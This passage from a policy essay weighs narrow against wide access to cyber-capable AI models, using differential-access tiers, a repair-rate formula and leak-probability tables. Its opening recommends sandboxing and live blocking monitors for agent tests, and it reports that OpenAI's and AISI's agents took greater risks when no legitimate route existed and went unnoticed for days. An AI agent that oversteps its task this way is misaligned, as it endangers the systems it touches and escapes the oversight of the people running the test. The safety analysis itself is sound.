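1. Treat internet access as something to justify for each test, and limit which sites an agent can reach.
2. Use monitoring that can block an action while the agent is working, instead of relying on general security alarms.
3. Assume that the agent may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could damage.
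4. Check that the task is clear and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access already cover part of the first point, by requiring limits on outgoing network traffic.

For a state security office testing its benefits website, this would mean giving the agent a copy of the site filled with invented claimants. The office would block every outside connection except those the agent needs, and give the agent passwords that work only on the copy. It would also tell the agent to stop and report if the task seemed impossible, since both OpenAI's and AISI's agents took greater risks when they could find no legitimate answer. Someone would need the authority to halt the test immediately, at any hour.

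A large bank can staff that role, but an office with one technician can't watch an agent for 15 hours. It would do better to run short tests during working hours or pay an intermediary to supervise them. Even then, the office should ask who will be watching and how quickly they can stop the agent, because AISI's specialists took up to three days to notice what their own agents were doing.

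## Weighing wide access against narrow access

Each organisation that receives a restricted model is one more place where an agent can escape or a thief can take over an account, which is a reason to keep the list of recipients short. But a hospital or software maker that isn't on the list may face attackers with an equivalent model before it has one itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that cyber defence is urgent. Both signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from late August 2026 asking for a global surge in defensive work. In the spring, they had disagreed about how many organisations should get the strongest tools, and how soon.

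### The case for a small group

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, it had no plans to make the model generally available. But it saw narrow access as temporary because it eventually wanted to offer models of this class at scale. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them on an Opus model that posed less risk.

Mythos Preview's early findings explain the caution. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Anyone with the model could look for flaws like these. But a maintainer's fix protects every user, so giving the model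 to maintainers and a few large firms provides much of the defensive benefit. If another thousand recipients had it, some of their reports would be duplicates, which would add to the work of maintainers who are already overloaded.

Access that is too narrow is also easier to correct than access that is too wide, because a developer can admit more people next month but can't take back a stolen exploit.

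Some research on "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers, supports this position for the most dangerous models. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three approaches:

| Approach | Suitable models | Who gets access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, such as models no better than open ones | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
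| Manage access | Medium risk, and some higher risk | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Complex administration that can delay honest users |
| Deny by default | Highest risk | A select few | Most defenders go without |

The strictest approach is for systems that would, for example, give a small criminal group the abilities of a nation-state, or exploit flaws so quickly that the normal disclosure process breaks down. GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over AISI's hardest range for a median of $168, arguably comes close, although nobody was defending the range. Even for such systems, *Asymmetry by Design* recommends giving some defenders access. It warns that refusing too many defenders creates an "offensive overhang", in which they fall behind the few states and companies that have the best models. If someone then steals one of those models, the defenders are less prepared than if they had used it themselves.

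Those who favor narrow access also need to say when it should be widened. Anthropic tied wider release to better safeguards but never published how many repairs would be enough. In October it opened its Mythos models to applicants in three tiers. Maintainers had by then fixed only about an eighth of the open-source flaws it had reported, so waiting for them to finish would have delayed wider access for a very long time.

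### The case for equipping many defenders

OpenAI decided in April not to limit access to a small circle of partners, because criminals will use whatever is available and even a capable mid-tier model gives them a real advantage. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, told CNN that OpenAI did not think it alone should decide who gets its tools and what matters most. Admitting more vetted users means OpenAI has to choose between them less often, though it still does the vetting.

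OpenAI developed the argument in its 21 October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The blueprint is built around the defenders' head start, which OpenAI calls the "defender's window". OpenAI wants governments to require frontier model developers, companies that host models, companies that build services on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants public investment in fixing decades-old problems, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Many of these can be fixed without a frontier model, so OpenAI is partly admitting that access alone won't be enough.

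In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman gives a small example of what wide access can do. He says he asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and that in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including settings that let anyone forge email from his address. It spent the next hour fixing them. A static personal site is an easy case, since nothing important breaks if the model gets a setting wrong. The example also weakens the case that restricted models are needed, because Brockman used one that anybody could buy.

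The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe also thinks defenders gain more from a new tool, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods. Attackers also have good reason to avoid closed models, whose developers watch for abuse and can cut them off, so restrictions on those models would mostly affect honest users.

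Saxe's claim on 1 July that "the sky is not falling" looks weaker after the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC traced that rise partly to resold access, so some attackers evidently do use closed models despite the monitoring. It also traced the rise partly to cheap open models, which supports Saxe's point that restricting closed models leaves attackers with alternatives.

Defenders also can't use AI in the same way as attackers, which is the main point of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, so comparing their numbers is not enough. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another target, but a hospital whose agent crashes its own server can harm patients. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), an Estonian group of officials and industry experts, write in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* that AI has made attacks cheaper while the defender's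 duty to be "lawful, reliable and right" has not changed. Because defenders must check every action, a thousand of them may get less out of a model than ten attackers.

### Buying time and using it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but matching last year's best model gets cheaper very quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

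A government that wants to stop novices from attacking the power grid with AI has to keep that skill from them permanently, and the number of people and machines it must watch grows every year. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner therefore calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying wide release for a limited time, or by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. They then have to use the time, for instance by training infrastructure operators and planning how to recover from a large attack. Toner concedes that the buffer could suddenly disappear if someone discovered a technique that made models already in public hands much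 better at hacking.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues already argued in 2024, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restriction relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it.

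Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence from history is mixed. They note that tools that find flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs have been "superhuman" at the job for years, and that these tools mostly strengthened defence even though attackers could also use them for free. But such tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem, so a model like Mythos Preview is more than a faster version of them. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that schools and hospitals are at real risk this time. They accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

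Almost nobody in this debate defends permanent restriction. The disagreement is over how to use a head start of a few months. In its blueprint, OpenAI also mentions "pacing the frontier", or slowing the leading developers so that safety can keep up, and promises proposals. On Toner's reasoning, pacing would do little to lengthen the head start on an existing capability, because followers can keep catching up while the leaders pause. It would delay the next dangerous capability, which might be more valuable than a longer head start on the current one.

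### How long the head start lasts

AISI's July estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks is still the firmest figure. In August, Brockman similarly said they were "only a few months behind the frontier". ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra in September, so if AISI's range still holds, an open-weight model should match that model on cyber tasks between January and April 2027.

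Developers of open models could try to slow this down by leaving hacking out of the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

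Filtering therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the model still scored 48 points higher than the previous version. This is probably because most of the skill comes from general coding and reasoning ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone has been able to download the weights since 4 November, and a capable attacker could try to retrain the model on the missing material. One test of one model isn't enough to show how well filtering works in general, and 9.5 points may matter more on hard attacks than on easy ones. Still, it would be unwise to count on filtering to provide many extra months.

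Defenders also lose part of any head start to slow adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that coding assistants took one to four years to become widespread among software developers, and that accurate diagnostic systems often need three to five more years to reach hospitals. Experts disagree about whether these delays will shrink. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal nearly seven months after its announcement, about as long as the upper end of AISI's estimate.

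OpenAI's *Defense Factory* depicts the window with three curves, for the frontier, the defenders and widely available models, and notes that they are illustrative, not measurements or forecasts. The English version is headlined *The defender's window is closing*. A simple calculation can show what the length of the window depends on.

### Illustration 1: how much defenders repair in time

Suppose a model finds a set of flaws on the first day, and each unrepaired flaw has the same chance of getting fixed on any given day, however old it is. If H is the length of the head start and T is the mean repair time, the share repaired when attackers catch up is:

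1 − e^(−H/T)

The table uses AISI's range for H, with six months in between. The values of T are assumptions.

| Mean repair time | Repaired after 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 3 months | 74% | 86% | 90% |
| 9 months | 36% | 49% | 54% |

How quickly an organisation can patch matters much more than whether the head start is closer to AISI's lowest or highest estimate. A browser maker that patches within weeks faces little risk even at the lowest estimate, while a plant that has to wait for a shutdown is at risk even at the highest.

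The result depends only on the ratio of the head start (H) to the repair time (T), so halving the repair time does as much good as doubling the head start. With a repair time of nine months, either change raises the repaired share after a six-month head start from 49% to 74%. Doubling the head start would require foreign developers of open models to slow down, but American companies and governments can, without anyone's permission, supply the engineers, money and tested patches needed to halve the repair time. For one recent security sprint, OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people to find, confirm and fix flaws in its own systems.

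The formula's worst assumption is that old flaws are as likely to get fixed as new ones. Verizon reports a median repair time of 43 days for flaws under active attack. From that median, the formula gives a T of about two months and predicts that 95% of flaws will be repaired after six months, yet organisations fully fixed only 26%. The median presumably covers only the repairs they finished and leaves out machines that nobody was ever going to patch, such as old controllers whose makers have stopped issuing updates.

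The calculation is also too optimistic because it uses a fixed number of flaws. Each stronger model finds more, and programmers write new ones. An attacker may need only one, so repairing 95% of them could still leave a way in. But some repairs reduce risk far more than others, and a team that starts with internet-facing machines will be safer than the percentage repaired suggests.

Access changes both T and H, although the formula holds them fixed. Additional recipients can shorten T by writing patches and fixing their own networks, or lengthen it by sending maintainers many more reports. They can also shorten H if one of them leaks the model.

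### Illustration 2: how the risk of a leak grows

Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak during the head start. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

| Recipients | Comparable programme | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Project Glasswing in April | 5% |
| 200 | Project Glasswing after June | 18% |
| 2,000 | Daybreak in September | 86% |
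| 5,000 | Hypothetical | 99% |

A developer that admits thousands of organisations should assume that a leak will happen and plan for it. To keep the overall risk of a leak at 5% with 5,000 recipients, it would have to reduce each recipient's chance of leaking to about 0.001%. A vetting form is unlikely to achieve that, so limiting the damage from each leak looks more promising.

The harm from a leak depends on what gets out, because a company can close a hijacked account but can't recall stolen weights. Glasswing and Daybreak customers never hold the weights, so for these programmes the table describes stolen or shared access. Adding customers doesn't create more copies of the model to steal, which is the best reason not to treat the 99% figure as an argument against wide access.

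A leak also does less harm the later it happens. If the weights leaked two months into a six-month head start, organisations with a mean repair time of nine months would have fixed 20% of their flaws, compared with 49% by the end of the six months. The same leak a week before an equivalent open model appeared would make almost no difference. This favours starting with narrow access and widening it steadily, since a restriction worth having in April may be pointless by November.

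The 0.1% figure is invented, and the real risk varies widely between recipients, since a spy agency will spend far more effort on a chip maker than on a small town. Leaks are also not independent, because many recipients use the same cloud services and contractors, so one break-in could expose dozens of them at once. For the same average risk, this makes both a month with no leaks and a month with many leaks more likely than the table implies. The best-documented leak of Mythos Preview falls outside this calculation, since it came through one of Anthropic's own contractors on launch day and would have happened even with no outside partners.

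### Options in between, and who loses

A developer can limit what each account may do. *Asymmetry by Design* sketches tiers in which operating-system makers get nearly unrestricted use, while security start-ups and researchers can write a proof-of-concept exploit but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing safety frameworks set out what developers should do as capability rises but give little guidance on who downstream may have access. It proposes using the frameworks' capability thresholds to assign users to tiers as well. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar in their cyber programmes.

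Limits on the amount of use work less well than limits on the kind of use. Searching a million lines of code might cost a defender about $6,000 at Mythos 5.2 prices. The same amount would pay for about 35 attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's range. A quota low enough to stop an attacker would therefore be far too low for most serious defensive work, and an attacker who needs more can try to buy a second account. Limits on the kind of use hurt independent researchers most, because they may have the skill for advanced work but no company to vouch for them.

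Both companies' programmes already allow only hosted use, in which the developer keeps the weights, though this doesn't prevent resale or distillation. It disadvantages organisations that can't send their data to outside computers, such as intelligence agencies and plants whose control networks have no outside connection. It also leaves allies vulnerable, since an American order can cut off a hosted model in an evening, as one did in June. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model it could run itself when hosted services refused to help, so a strict hosted-only policy may also push some defenders towards foreign software.

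Using intermediaries reduces the number of organisations with access to the model. If 35 security firms served 5,000 clients, the chance of a leak would be 3% instead of 99% under the assumptions above. The 3% figure understates the risk, because each firm would be a far more attractive target than the average client and could expose many networks at once. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* makes this point about OpenAI's plan and notes that the plan shifts more of the oversight risk onto intermediaries. It cites a 2026 report by the security company Guardz that found widespread abuse of the remote-management tools such firms use to reach their clients' machines.

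*Asymmetry by Design* describes an extreme hypothetical in which a single operator, such as a government, keeps a highly capable model to itself and attacks other organisations' systems at their request to show them what a nation-state could do. Very few people would have access to the model, but clients would face a long queue and have to trust the operator with a list of their worst weaknesses. Small utilities lose out under any form of narrow access that puts paying customers first. Small security firms that the developer leaves out also suffer, because they have to compete with rivals that have the better model.

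The last option is to share the model's findings but not access to the model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that in cyber conflict the advantage comes from using a capability, and that revealing too much about a threat lets defenders make it useless. Publishing a fix helps defenders in the same way. A county can install the fix without being vetted, and it benefits more than an agency with a licence that nobody has time to use.

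But publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look. Raieste and colleagues write that attackers now exploit flaws within days of disclosure, and sometimes hours, rather than months. Organisations that patch slowly may therefore be worse off for a while than if the flaw had stayed unknown, and these are often the small hospitals and utilities that the plans promise to protect. Shared findings also don't help protect a state agency's custom benefits system or a pump left open to the internet, because nobody else will search them. The operators of such systems need someone to run a model on their own networks, or just a technician with time to fix the problem.
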